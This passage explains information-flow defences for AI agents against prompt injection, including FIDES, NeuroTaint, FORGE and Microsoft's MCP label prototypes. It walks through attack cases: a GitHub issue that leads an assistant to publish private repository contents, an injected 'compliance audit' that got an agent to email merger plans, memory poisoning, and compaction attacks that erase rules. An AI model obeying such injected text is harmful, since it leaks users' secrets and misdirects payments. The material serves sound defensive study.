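6. If the call passes, the loop runs the tool. The result takes the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. Any data the tool may have changed gets the same label. The result then becomes the next message.

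In the formal description, a failed check ends the run, but in the version Costa and colleagues tested, the model receives a notice that the policy blocked the call and can try something else.

One untrusted email blocks every later payment because the join in the second step can raise the history's label from T to U but can never lower it. The table shows a run of the invoice agent with the basic planner.

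| Step | Label of the new item | Label of the history afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asks the agent to pay the invoices due this week | T | T |
| The model calls the tool that reads the mailbox | T | T |
| The tool returns the invoice for $4,800 | U | U |
| The model calls the tool that looks up the supplier | U | U |
| The tool returns the cached account number | U | U |
| The model calls the tool that fetches the exchange-rate page | U | U |
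| The tool returns the page, with a rate of $1.20 to the euro | U | U |
| The model calls the payment tool with the account number, €4,000 and a memo | U for the call and all three arguments | The loop blocks the call |

The lookups go through because they are not high-impact actions. The payment would fail even if the supplier record were trusted, since the lookup result inherits the label of the lookup call. This is cautious but reasonable, because text in the email could have led the model to look up the wrong supplier.

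As under Biba's low-water-mark rule, the email's content makes no difference, so even a newsletter would block the payment. Anyone who can get an email into the mailbox can therefore stop the agent from paying, but cannot make it pay.

### Variables, a quarantined model and separate argument labels

FIDES can avoid this deadlock by keeping untrusted text out of the history. When a tool returns data that would raise the history's label, the planner stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The planner handles each field separately, so the model still receives any trusted fields in the same result. The model can use the variable's name as an argument in a later call, and the planner inserts the stored value and its label just before the call runs.

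Variables are enough for a request such as forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague. The model calls the mail tool, whose output is stored in a variable, and then passes the variable's name to the messaging tool without ever reading the emails.

Summarizing the emails requires a model that reads them. FIDES uses a quarantined model with no tools for this, an idea from the dual LLM pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The main model supplies a question and the names of variables, and the planner stores the quarantined model's answer in a new variable. The answer's label is the join of the history's label and the labels of those variables, so an answer based on an email is still untrusted.

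Hostile text can still mislead the quarantined model. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the model to produce an empty summary. In our case, hidden text in the invoice could make it report an amount of $48,000. The quarantined model has no tools, so the text cannot make it call one, and the main model never reads the text or the false amount.

The basic planner gives a call and all its arguments one label, taken from the history. With variables, a trusted call can have untrusted arguments, so labeling each argument separately becomes useful. The policy can then treat each argument according to its role, as PACT does.

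In the second run below, the mailbox contains a single email, an invoice due this week. The agent also has a calculator tool, because the main model cannot see the numbers it needs to divide.

| Step | Labels | Label of the history afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The employee makes the request | Request T | T |
| The main model calls the mailbox tool, and the planner stores the email in a variable | Call T, email U | T |
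| The quarantined model extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the invoice number into three variables | Call T, email U, answers U | T |
| The main model looks up the supplier, and the planner stores the account number in a variable | Call T, supplier's name U, account number U | T |
| The main model fetches the exchange-rate page, and the quarantined model extracts the rate | Calls T, page U, rate U | T |
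| The main model calls the calculator with the amount and the rate | Call T, both arguments U, result U | T |
| The main model calls the payment tool with the account number, the amount in euros and the invoice number as the memo | Call T, all three arguments U | T |

A policy that requires every argument to be trusted will block the payment, but one that checks only the call's label will allow it, even if a thief supplied the account number. Costa and colleagues used the second kind of policy for the money-transfer tool in their tests. It prevents an injected instruction from starting a payment, but a false account number can still redirect a payment the user requested.

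For the invoice agent, a better policy would require the call, account number and amount to be trusted, but allow an untrusted memo. This policy still blocks the payment in the table, but with variables, only the account number and amount need to be checked, because the decision to pay is based on the employee's request. With the basic planner, that decision was also suspect, so verifying the account number would not have been enough.

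CaMeL is another system for separating untrusted data from an agent's decisions. According to Costa and colleagues, it uses a similar pair of models and a planner that writes code. Wang and colleagues group it with methods that separate control flow from data flow.

### Tasks in which the data determines the next step

The second run relied on the assumption that the email was an invoice and that payment was due this week. The main model could not have checked this because it never read the email.

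Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final answer complete it whatever the data contains. The sequence may contain variables, so forwarding three emails is data-independent even though their text varies. Summarizing them is also data-independent if a quarantined model writes the summary.

In a data-dependent task, the right actions depend on the data. One example from the paper is a request to look up a hotel's reviews and book a room if the rating is above 4. The agent should book a hotel rated 4.5 but not one rated 3, so the planner needs some information about the rating before it can decide whether to book. "Pay the invoices due this week" is also data-dependent, because the due dates determine which payments the agent should make and how many.

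This is why variables and quarantined models help less here. If the main model opens the variable to read the rating, the history becomes untrusted and the policy blocks the booking, but otherwise the model has to guess. As a compromise, FIDES lets the policy accept an untrusted yes or no, in this case from the quarantined model, although a hotel owner could still get bookings by posting false reviews.

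Costa and colleagues classified 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark as data-dependent, compared with about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the messaging tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a transfer. A policy against acting on untrusted text has to block such a task, because the file is supposed to determine the action.

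Sometimes the user can keep untrusted data from influencing a choice by making that choice in the request. An employee who writes "pay invoice 1047 from our packaging supplier" has already decided which invoice to pay. The agent still has to find and verify the account number and the amount, but no email determines how many payments it will attempt.

### Explicit flows and the choice of path

Costa and colleagues prove that their loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. They state it for confidentiality, where the concern is what an outsider can learn. Suppose that *d*₁ and *d*₂ are two possible states of the agent's data that look the same to an outsider, written *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂. Let *g* be the combined effect on the data of the particular steps that the agent took. Explicit secrecy requires that:

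if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂)

In other words, running the same steps on either state must leave results that the outsider still cannot tell apart. This rules out copying a secret into a public message, but the choice of steps can still reveal information because the definition holds the steps fixed.

For example, a company might tell its agent to pay a supplier early whenever the bank balance is above €100,000. The step "send €4,000 to the supplier" has the same visible effect at any balance, so it satisfies explicit secrecy. But a supplier who knows the rule and receives an early payment learns that the balance is above €100,000.

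A stronger property, non-interference, also covers this case. It compares whole runs, including the agent's choices, and requires that changes in secret data never change anything an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive. Once the agent had called a tool that might read secret data, it could essentially no longer call any tool with publicly visible effects. After checking the company's balance, our agent could not pay a supplier or answer an email. Much office work involves consulting internal records and then dealing with someone outside, so such an agent would be of little use. FIDES compromises by tracking only explicit flows, as do web browsers and the phone-monitoring system TaintDroid.

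Integrity concerns what an outsider can cause. The history's label catches text that the model reads before choosing a call, so the loop covers the usual form of prompt injection, but it misses signals that reach the model without a label of their own. One of the runs printed in the FIDES paper contains such a signal, although Costa and colleagues present it as an ordinary working example. A user asks the agent to find the messaging channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The planner hides the channel names and message text, but the model still receives a set of placeholders for each message. It adds Alice to a channel that has no messages. The history stayed trusted, yet anyone able to post in that channel could have changed the outcome.

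The invoice agent has a similar gap. If it attempts one payment for each email in a folder, a stranger can cause an extra attempt by sending an email, even though the main model never reads that email. The requirement for a trusted account number would stop the payment, which is a good reason to check the call's arguments as well as the call itself.

The guarantee also depends on Costa and colleagues' assumption that the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions can be trusted. This is doubtful for tool descriptions from someone else's MCP server, because the server's operator writes them and could hide an instruction there. The guarantee also doesn't cover information leaked through timing. Even when all the data is trusted, the model can still misread a request and call the wrong tool.

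### Conservative and permissive labels

A conservative label records which data could have influenced an output. Over a long run, almost everything ends up labeled untrusted, which researchers call label creep. Suppose our employee asks the agent to pay a fixed monthly rent to an account listed in a trusted record, and the agent opens an unrelated newsletter first. With the basic planner, opening the newsletter blocks the payment.

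Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose to keep only the labels of inputs that the model needed. Their method first lets the model produce an output *y* from the full context *C*. It then removes the documents with the worst labels, which leaves a smaller context *C*′, and measures how well the model would still predict the same output. The smaller context is good enough if:

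*q*(*y* | *C*) − *q*(*y* | *C*′) ≤ λ

Here *q* is the negative of perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, and λ is the largest loss of quality the developer will tolerate. If the rent call has a perplexity of 1.8 with the newsletter and 1.9 without it, the loss is 0.1, so a developer who has set λ to 0.2 can leave the newsletter out.

The method runs the model again on the smaller context and uses the new output, rather than just attaching a better label to the original. The newsletter cannot have affected the new output because the smaller context excludes it. An attacker can still write text that changes the original output so much that the test fails. The output then keeps its untrusted label and the payment stays blocked, so the attacker can only delay it.

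Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on synthetic personal records, news articles and agent conversations. The method found the exact label in at least 75% of cases and improved the label in at least 50% of cases on every dataset. In more than 85% of cases on the agent conversations, it gave a more permissive label than a baseline that relied on the model's introspection. It needs extra runs of the model and depends on the input labels being correct.

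Removing irrelevant inputs would solve the newsletter problem, but it cannot help when the agent needs the untrusted data. The $4,800 comes from the emailed invoice, so without the email the model has no amount to pay.

### NeuroTaint's search for actual influence

Labels that follow the path of the data also have a different weakness. They show that a web page came before a report, but not whether anything from the page ended up in it. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, an auditor that examines the log of a finished run and looks for evidence of influence. It distinguishes three kinds:

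- *Explicit content propagation*: material from the source appears in the arguments of a later call, perhaps in different words. In one test case, a web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo and to rewrite the note in polished language.
- *Implicit control influence*: the source changes which tool the agent calls, or whether it calls one, without supplying the arguments. In another case, a search result contains a false compliance rule, and the agent sends its findings to an outside address when it would normally have run some code.
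- *Asynchronous provenance reuse*: the influence passes through stored memory into a later session or to another agent.

To trace content from a source into later calls, NeuroTaint plants a random marker in the source and checks whether the marker appears in those calls. It also compares the wording of the source and the call, and then their meaning, using numerical representations of sentences. For long documents, it repeats the comparison piece by piece, because one hostile paragraph has little effect on the meaning of the whole page.

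If it finds no matching content, NeuroTaint tests whether the suspect source influenced the agent's choice. It replaces the source in a copy of the history with a neutral sentence, such as "No relevant information found", then asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. A "no" counts as evidence that the source caused the call. This test can detect influence that comparing text misses, but it relies on one model's prediction of what another would have done. Cai and colleagues caution that the accompanying confidence score is the model's own estimate, not a calibrated probability.

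### Influence that passes through memory

Data that an agent stores in memory can influence an action days later. In one of NeuroTaint's test cases, an agent saves a confidential sales forecast in a note on Monday. On Thursday, a new session retrieves the note and copies the forecast into a report. If the labels existed only in the working memory of Monday's program, they are gone by Thursday, and the note looks like the agent's own knowledge. NeuroTaint saves the labels with the note, along with a graph of how the data moved, and restores both when a later session retrieves the note.

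The formal rules of FIDES cover this case in principle, because they also label data that a tool writes to storage, but the database or memory system has to save those labels and return them with the data. Wang and colleagues recommend storing each item's source, date, supporting evidence and history of changes, along with whether it is a raw observation, an extracted fact or the agent's own inference. For example, if an agent stores only "this supplier prefers its new account", the record doesn't show that the preference came from one unverified email.

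Researchers have attacked agents through their memory. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which text from web pages, documents or code repositories entered an agent's memory and later influenced its behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that research teams published four attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July, one of which used poisoned memory.

### TaintBench and the limits of detection

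Cai and colleagues found no benchmark that labelled flows from a source to an action, so they built one, TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 open-source agent frameworks. In half of them, an attacker's content reaches or changes a sensitive call. In the other half, the agent may read the same kind of source and make the same kind of call, but the source does not influence it. Two of the researchers reviewed every scenario template and finalized the labels before comparing the detectors. The team ran each scenario five times, with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model, and took the majority verdict.

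| Result on TaintBench | NeuroTaint | FIDES, used as a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 scenarios without a flow | 16 | 106 |
| Precision (share of alarms that were correct) | 92.1% | 50.5% |
| Recall (share of real flows found) | 93.5% | 54.0% |
| Implicit control influences found, out of 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flows across sessions or agents found, out of 30 | 28 | 5 |

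The comparison is less damaging to FIDES than it looks, because Cai and colleagues used FIDES to report paths from sources to calls, whereas it was designed to control what an agent may do. Most of its false alarms came from scenarios in which the agent read an untrusted source and then made a sensitive call that the source had not influenced. A conservative checkpoint deliberately stops such calls because it has to decide before anyone can establish what influenced them. The false alarms are a fair measure of how much legitimate work this caution could block, but they are not security failures.

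The missed flows are more worrying, though 40 of the 92 came from four frameworks on which FIDES raised no alarms, possibly because of how the researchers connected it to them. On the other 16 frameworks, FIDES found 108 of 160 flows (67.5%), while NeuroTaint found 147 (91.9%). FIDES's poor result across sessions is consistent with labels disappearing when they aren't stored.

NeuroTaint also had an advantage because its own developers had designed the benchmark around the three kinds of influence it looks for. On two older benchmarks, which label unsafe actions rather than flows, the two systems scored almost the same. NeuroTaint also raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the agent's output only shared a topic with an untrusted source, which could be a problem for a company whose invoices all look alike. Wang and colleagues list both systems among the work that had not yet passed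 peer review.

A detector that works only after the run could not replace enforcement for payments, even if it were much better, because by then the bank has sent the money. Cai and colleagues describe NeuroTaint as a complement to systems that block actions during a run. A developer could run the same tests before each payment, but the tests missed 13 of the 200 flows, and an attacker can keep rewording a message until it gets through. The model that judges the agent's choices also reads the original history, including the attacker's text, so an attacker could try to influence that model too. A conservative label does not depend on the wording of an attack, as long as the software has labelled the source correctly and kept the label attached.

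An audit is still useful for finding how far the damage spread. If the company learns in June that a thief changed the supplier's directory entry in March, it has to block new payments to the false account number and find the earlier payments, supplier records and stored notes that relied on it, including any in which the agent rephrased it or acted on it in a later session. NeuroTaint's audits added an average of 0.25 seconds for each unit of execution, so a company could practically run them on every payment.

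## Writing the rule and enforcing it at the tool call

An audit can trace a wrong payment after the bank has sent it. To stop the payment, the orchestrator needs a rule that turns labels into a decision before it runs the call. Costa and colleagues give the basic rule for high-impact actions, which they call consequential. Suppose the model proposes a call to tool *f* with arguments *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. Let ℓ(*f*) be the label of the decision to call the tool and ℓ(*a*) the label of an argument. The call may run only if:

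ℓ(*f*) ⊔ ℓ(*a*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*a*ₙ) = T

The join is T only if every label in it is T, so a single untrusted argument blocks the call.

This rule would stop our invoice agent from copying an invoice number out of an email into a payment memo. A finer rule checks only the arguments that need protection. If *P* is the set of those arguments, the call may run only if:

ℓ(*f*) ⊔ (the join of ℓ(*a*) for every *a* in *P*) = T

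For a payment, *P* contains the account number and the amount but not the memo.

The finer rule depends more on a complete inventory of arguments, because an argument missing from *P* is unprotected. If the bank later adds a field for an intermediary bank, a developer may forget to add it to *P*. It is safer to list the arguments that may be untrusted and protect all the others.

### Allow, deny or ask

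Most designs let a rule allow a call, deny it, or ask a person, because a rule that could only allow or deny would either block too many honest payments or let too many doubtful ones through. Deny should be the default, so that a call runs only if some line of the rule permits it. A missing label or a tool without a rule then delays a payment instead of letting it through unchecked.

The invoice agent's payment rule could look like this:

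```
rule for send_payment(account, amount, memo):

    if the call is trusted and the account is trusted:
        if the amount is trusted:      ALLOW
        if the amount is untrusted:    ASK

    in every other case:               DENY
```

The rule doesn't check the memo, so the memo may be untrusted. An amount with no label matches neither inner line, so the orchestrator denies the call. The table shows three payments that the agent might propose when variables keep untrusted text away from the main model.

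| Proposed payment | Call | Account | Amount | Memo | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €4,000 for the emailed invoice, to the account in the cached supplier record | T | U | U | U | Deny |
| The same payment, after the finance department has verified the account number | T | T | U | U | Ask |
| €2,500 in monthly rent, with the account and amount from a trusted record and a memo from the landlord's email | T | T | T | U | Allow |

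The rule is stricter about the account number than the amount because a person can judge an amount more easily. An employee who ordered $4,800 of packaging will probably notice a bill for $48,000. But a thief's account number looks as plausible as the supplier's, so the employee's approval achieves little until someone has checked the number. The check must also confirm that the account belongs to the right supplier, because the supplier's name came from the email too.

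If the main model had read the email directly, the orchestrator would deny all three payments, and the employee would have to start the rent payment in a new run.

### Microsoft's prototypes

In June 2026, Microsoft described prototypes that apply such rules to tools connected through MCP. The protocol already lets clients and servers attach metadata to their messages, and the prototypes use this metadata to carry labels. The server labels the results its tools return, and the orchestrator labels each call it sends. Software that doesn't recognize the labels can ignore them.

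A label can cover a whole call or a single part of it. In Microsoft's example, a call to post in a chat channel is untrusted as a whole, but the text of the message has its own label marking it as trusted and listing the two people who may read it. Parts without their own label take the label of the part that contains them. A payment call could use the same format, with a trusted label for the whole call and an untrusted one for the memo. The orchestrator has to write these labels, because a model that had followed an injected instruction could label its own call as trusted.

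The prototypes express rules in Rego, the language of the open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent. Each rule takes the proposed call and its labels as input and returns allow, deny or ask. Microsoft's sample rule for the chat tool denies by default. It allows the message if the call arose in a trusted context, or if everyone in the channel may already read the text. Otherwise it asks the user to decide and lists the people who would gain access. The rule can call a read-only tool on the chat server to find out who is in the channel. If that lookup fails and the context is untrusted, the rule denies the message.

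This sample rule protects secrets, so it would be the wrong model for a payment. It allows a message from an untrusted context as long as its recipients are allowed to read the text, but a payment can do damage without revealing anything.

Microsoft also released a gateway, a program that sits between the orchestrator and tool servers that don't support labels. For each tool, a developer has to describe the structure of its results, write a short function that computes their labels, and write or choose a rule. Microsoft also added experimental support for labels to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, and Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Copilot CLI keeps one label for its whole context and attaches it to every call. Agent Framework checks the labels before and after each tool call and can hide untrusted results in variables.

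In Agent Framework, a developer can mark a tool as not accepting untrusted context. According to Microsoft's documentation, when a call breaks a rule, the software can block it, ask the user to approve it, or allow it and log it in a dry run. A dry run is useful for a company with a working agent because the log shows which legitimate calls the rule would have blocked.

The marking applies to the whole tool and the whole context, so it can't distinguish a payee from a memo. The developer also has to mark each tool explicitly. In the documentation's example, a file-reading tool without the marking still runs after the agent has read a malicious text. That may be acceptable for reading a file, but if a developer forgets to mark a payment tool, malicious text could trigger a payment.

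### The GitHub issue attack

Microsoft's main example is an attack that researchers demonstrated in 2025 on coding assistants connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in public and private repositories. Anyone can report a problem with a public repository by opening an "issue". Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, goes through the attack call by call:

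1. A developer asks the assistant to fetch the issues in a public repository and address them.
2. The assistant calls the tool that lists issues. One of them praises the project, then asks for a new chapter about its author and a list of the author's other projects. It adds that the author doesn't care about privacy.
3. The assistant lists all the repositories that the developer's key can open, including a private one.
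4. It reads the introductory file of each repository.
5. It writes what it has found into the public repository, where anyone can read it.

The developer's key permits every call in this sequence, so GitHub's permission check does not block any of them, just as the operating system did not block Hardy's compiler.

The issue is labeled untrusted and public, and the contents of the private repository are labeled trusted and private. After the fourth step, the context is untrusted and private. Microsoft's rule stops an agent in that state from posting publicly, so the fifth step fails. An assistant that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, is not interrupted.

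The basic rule for high-impact actions would also have stopped the attack, but it would have prevented the assistant from answering any public issue, since strangers write them all. Microsoft's rule is more useful here because it lets the assistant reply as long as it has read nothing private. However, a malicious issue can still influence what the assistant posts, for example by getting it to give a misleading answer or link to the attacker's site.

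SAMOS, the gateway that Ntousakis designed, blocks the attack at an earlier step. Once a session has read public data, SAMOS stops it from opening a private repository, so the private text never reaches the model. The same rule would also stop the assistant from fixing a private library after reading a public bug report, even if a developer asked it to.

SAMOS labels each tool as a whole, but the same GitHub tool reads both public and private files. Ntousakis suggests either changing the tool to report the confidentiality of each result or splitting it into two tools. The thesis works through this one case and reports no measurements.

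Microsoft acknowledges that its prototypes left a lot out. Copilot CLI had rules for only some of GitHub's tools and none for other MCP servers. The gateway covered only selected tools from Microsoft's office products. The label format was a proposal that the MCP community had yet to discuss and agree on. Agent Framework's support was experimental and available only in Python. Once untrusted text entered the context, the rest of the run stayed untrusted unless the developer explicitly removed it. A company could try these prototypes on an invoice agent, but it would have to write most of the labels and rules itself.

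### Rules over a whole history

Some rules depend on earlier steps in a run. For example, a company may want to release a payment only if the agent has already matched the invoice to an order. The labels on the payment call record who could have influenced it but not which steps came before it, so they aren't enough to check this rule. Costa and colleagues note that their loop could keep the full history and check rules against it.

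*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a company's rules. FORGE records each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph and links it to the later events that may depend on it. Before a call runs, FORGE turns the relevant part of the graph into a list of facts and applies the rules to them. If any rule denies the call, it doesn't run, even if another rule allows it.

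The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language in which each rule derives new facts from known ones. A Datalog rule can refer to itself, so two rules are enough to trace taint through any number of steps. The first marks an event as tainted if it is untrusted input, and the second marks an event as tainted if it depends on a tainted event. Evaluating Datalog rules always finishes with a definite answer, so a complicated rule won't cause a payment to hang.

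Put in plain words, FORGE's rule for destinations is:

*Block a call that sends something out if untrusted data may have influenced it and any of its destinations cannot be traced to the user's request or another trusted source.*

This rule lets the agent email a colleague whose address an employee typed, even if the agent then reads a hostile web page. It blocks an email to an address that appears only on the page. A companion rule blocks calls with no destination, since an empty field would otherwise pass the test.

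The phrase "another trusted source" is important for the invoice agent because, if the company treats its supplier database as trusted, an account number that a thief planted in the outside directory will satisfy the rule.

Requests that describe a target without naming it are harder to check. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the largest file in a folder. Every file name comes from the same tool listing, so tracing a name's origin can't show whether the agent chose the right file. FORGE works out the largest file from the listing and compares it with the agent's choice.

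Palumbo and colleagues found two ways around this check. After deleting the largest file, the agent could list the files again and delete the next largest. It could also run a search that returns only one file, which would then count as the largest. They therefore added a rule that blocks the deletion if any listing in the run identifies a different file as the largest.

The researchers tested their rules on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o as the agent's model. They ran each of the 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times in each configuration. The table gives the results for agents that also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results. The tool filter is a simpler defence in which a model reads the request and decides in advance which tools the agent may use.

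| Defence, in addition to the reminder | Attacks scored as successful | Attacks scored as successful, leaving out those whose calls were all blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FIDES rule, based on the context's label | 0.6% | 0.3% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE's rules, based on each argument's origin | 0.9% | 0.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

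Checking each argument's origin let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks as the FIDES rule did, with about the same security. The comparison is a little unfair to FIDES as a whole, because Palumbo and colleagues ran its rule on AgentDojo's standard agent, without FIDES's variables. But even with FORGE's rules, the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks than with the reminder alone.

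The attacks that still succeeded show the limits of such rules. In one, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a certain hotel in its final answer, which requires no tool call for FORGE to block. In another, which worked only without the reminder, the agent booked the most expensive hotel in Paris for the dates the user wanted. The user had set a price limit, but the researchers had written no rule that compared prices. All the attacks followed one standard template, so the results don't show how well the rules would work against an attacker who had studied them.

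Palumbo and colleagues also tested approvals, using a group of agents that look up drug labels in a US Food and Drug Administration database. Each agent had to obtain a supervisor's approval before its first query, and an approval from an earlier session didn't count. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none and still reached the correct answer in every trial. FORGE's refusal messages included the missing approval and how to request it, so the agents could recover and try again. When a payment is refused, the message to the invoice agent could likewise include which check the account number still needs.

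A Datalog rule can require an earlier step, but the language has no built-in notion of time, so a cap of €10,000 per supplier per week needs extra bookkeeping with dates. FORGE also doesn't infer what a user would want, so someone has to write the rules before the run. If a language model translates them from English, a person should check that it hasn't left out a condition.

### Where to put the check

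FORGE's guarantee assumes that every relevant call passes through the checkpoint and that the checkpoint has an accurate record of what led to the call. No single place in the system is best for satisfying both assumptions.

| Place | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The user's request, the history of the run and the label of each argument | Calls by code that bypasses the orchestrator, and calls by other agents |
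| Gateway | Calls to all the tool servers behind it, and their results | Calls to servers that the agent reaches directly, local commands, and text that entered the context by another route |
| The tool's own server | Its own calls, their arguments and the records it manages | Calls to other tools, and changes that reach the same records by another route |
| Payment or database system | Every request that reaches it, with the sender's credentials | The origin of the arguments, and actions in other systems |

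The orchestrator is the natural place for a rule about labels because it assembles the context and can track where each part came from. However, it can't block actions that bypass it. For example, an agent that can run shell commands and read the company's bank key can send a payment request straight to the bank without calling the payment tool. FORGE also intercepts requests made through two common Python web libraries, but Palumbo and colleagues say it misses code that opens a network connection by lower-level means.

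A gateway can apply the same rules to several agents, including ones whose code the company can't change. To use SAMOS, a user replaces the list of tool servers in the agent's settings with the gateway's address. Calls to a server that someone leaves on the list, or adds later, would bypass the gateway. A gateway also can't determine whether the user typed an account number or the model copied it from a web page, unless the agent's software sends source labels with the call.

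A tool's server has the most information about its own data. A supplier database could refuse to change an account number unless the request includes proof of a check, whichever agent sends it. But the server has to rely on the caller for accurate labels. In Microsoft's design, a server can publish a rule along with its tools, but the client or the gateway has to apply it, and a client that doesn't recognize the rule will ignore it.

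The bank or database is the last place to stop a call and the hardest check to bypass. It can refuse an unknown payee or an excessive amount even if every earlier check has failed. It normally receives no labels showing where the data came from, so a €4,000 payment to a thief looks the same as one to a supplier. Its limits reduce the possible loss but can't replace a rule about where the account number came from.

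These checks work best together, and keeping credentials from the agent can close the largest gap between them. FORGE's checkpoint can add a password or key to a web request after approving it. If the agent never has the bank's key, any request that bypasses the checkpoint will lack the key, and the bank will reject it.

### Why a rule in the prompt is not enough

The easiest way to impose a rule is to write it into the model's instructions, for example "never pay an account number taken from an email", but the model may ignore it. Palumbo and colleagues told an agent not to leak secrets, then had it summarize a document containing an injected request disguised as part of a mandatory compliance audit. In all five trials, the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker. With rules enforced outside the model, no secrets leaked in any trial. The trials used one small model, GPT-4.1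 mini. A newer one might have resisted, but the outcome would still depend on the model's judgment.

A rule in the prompt can also disappear before the model makes its decision. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run the orchestrator drops older messages or replaces them with a summary. This process, called context compaction, may treat a safety rule like any other old message. A summary can be worse than a deletion because it leaves something that looks like the rule. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of "delete artifacts only if verification Z succeeds", which a summary might turn into "cleanup artifacts when appropriate".

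Santos-Grueiro measured how often rules survive when an agent framework shortens the history to fit a limit. He took records of real runs from two frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, and inserted a rule either in a protected part of the context or as an ordinary early message. He then reduced the available space and checked whether the rule was still there when the model had to act. The protected rule survived in every case at every setting. When there was three times as much other text as would fit, the rule in an ordinary message survived in 0% to 16% of cases, depending on how the framework shortened the history. It survived more often only in configurations that kept everything by exceeding the limit.

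These figures come from a stress test and don't show how often companies' agents lose their rules. In the original records, the text never filled more than about 11% of the available space. In a separate test of 90 runs with five models, the rule was missing or damaged in all 20 runs meant to produce that failure, but no model proposed a forbidden action in any of the 90. The tool descriptions still contained hints of the rule, which may have helped.

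Other researchers are more worried about the consequences. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) warns that an agent may skip a verification step its user required, and illustrates the risk with an email inbox experiment. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes a deliberate attack in which an outsider influences the compaction so that it deletes a legitimate rule. Such an attack can let a payment through by removing the rule that would have stopped it, without including any instruction to pay.

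Protecting the rule's place in the context helps, but a long list of rules may not fit. One method copied the relevant rules into each prompt as space allowed. In 25 of 48 test cases designed to overload the context, it left out some of those rules, and the model went ahead without them. When Santos-Grueiro added a check that all the rules fitted, the software stopped in those 25 cases instead. He recommends such a check along with enforcement at the tool call, since a model can break a rule even when the rule is in its context.

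Rules that a user adds during a run are the easiest to lose. If the employee types "don't pay any new suppliers until I'm back on Thursday", the instruction exists only in the conversation, and the payment rule above contains nothing about new suppliers. The orchestrator has to store the instruction as a condition that the checkpoint can test, and show the employee how it interpreted the instruction. Otherwise the agent may lose the instruction before Thursday.

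## Checking outside data so that an action may rely on it

The payment rule above blocks the $4,800 invoice, and nearly every other invoice the company receives, until software or a person endorses the supplier's account number. Endorsing the number means checking it, raising its label and recording the step. Costa and colleagues call endorsement and its counterpart for releasing secrets "escape hatches".

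An endorsement should cover as little as possible. Suppose an emailed invoice prompts the finance department to call the supplier on a number it has used for years, and the supplier confirms its bank account. The call shows that the account belonged to the supplier on that day, but not that the supplier sent the invoice or that the amount is right, so the email stays untrusted. The record of the endorsement should therefore include the value that was checked, the purpose it was approved for, how it was checked, the date and an expiry date.

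The agent's model must not be able to endorse data on its own judgment. If it could raise an invoice's label whenever the invoice looked genuine, an attacker could use hidden text in the invoice to trick the model into raising the label, and the checkpoint would then let the payment through.

### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson published a model of integrity for businesses, where correct accounts often matter more than secrecy. Biba's model assigns levels to users and data and compares them. In Clark and Wilson's model, users of any rank can change protected data only by running approved programs, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. A bank clerk, for example, can't type a new balance into an account but can run the program that records a deposit.

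In the model, protected data is *constrained* and all data from outside is *unconstrained*. A *transformation procedure* is a program that takes the protected data from one valid state to another, and someone must certify that it does so before anyone may use it. If a procedure accepts unconstrained data, the certification must show that, for every possible input, the procedure either produces a valid constrained item or rejects the input.

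A procedure for new bank details could look like this:

```
procedure accept_account(number, supplier):

    if the supplier is not in the supplier file:             REJECT
    if the number fails the format check:                    REJECT
    if finance has not confirmed the number for supplier:    REJECT

    otherwise: store the number as the supplier's confirmed account,
               trusted for payments to that supplier, and log the check
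```

A developer can work out what these lines of code do with any account number, including one a thief chose. Nobody can do this for a language model that reads whole emails, because there are too many possible emails and the model's answer isn't determined by code a person can read. The model can propose a new account number, but an ordinary program has to accept or reject it.

Several of Clark and Wilson's other rules also suit an agent. Every procedure must log enough to reconstruct what it did. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it, so a developer who writes a lax check can't also use it to pay a friend. A separate verification procedure confirms that the protected data is still valid. At our company, a nightly job could compare each supplier's account number with the log of confirmations. It would find a number that the agent, or an employee with database access, had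 changed outside the certified procedure.

Under the model, each business defines "valid" for itself, and its definition can be too weak. Without its third check, the procedure above would still accept or reject every input, but it would accept any correctly formatted account number that a thief supplied.

### Format and range checks

The simplest checks use only the value itself. Many account numbers include check digits, which the bank calculates from the other characters. To check an international bank account number (IBAN), software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number and divides the result by 97. If the remainder isn't 1, the IBAN is wrong. This check catches any single mistyped digit, but it doesn't catch a thief's real IBAN, because its check digits are valid too.

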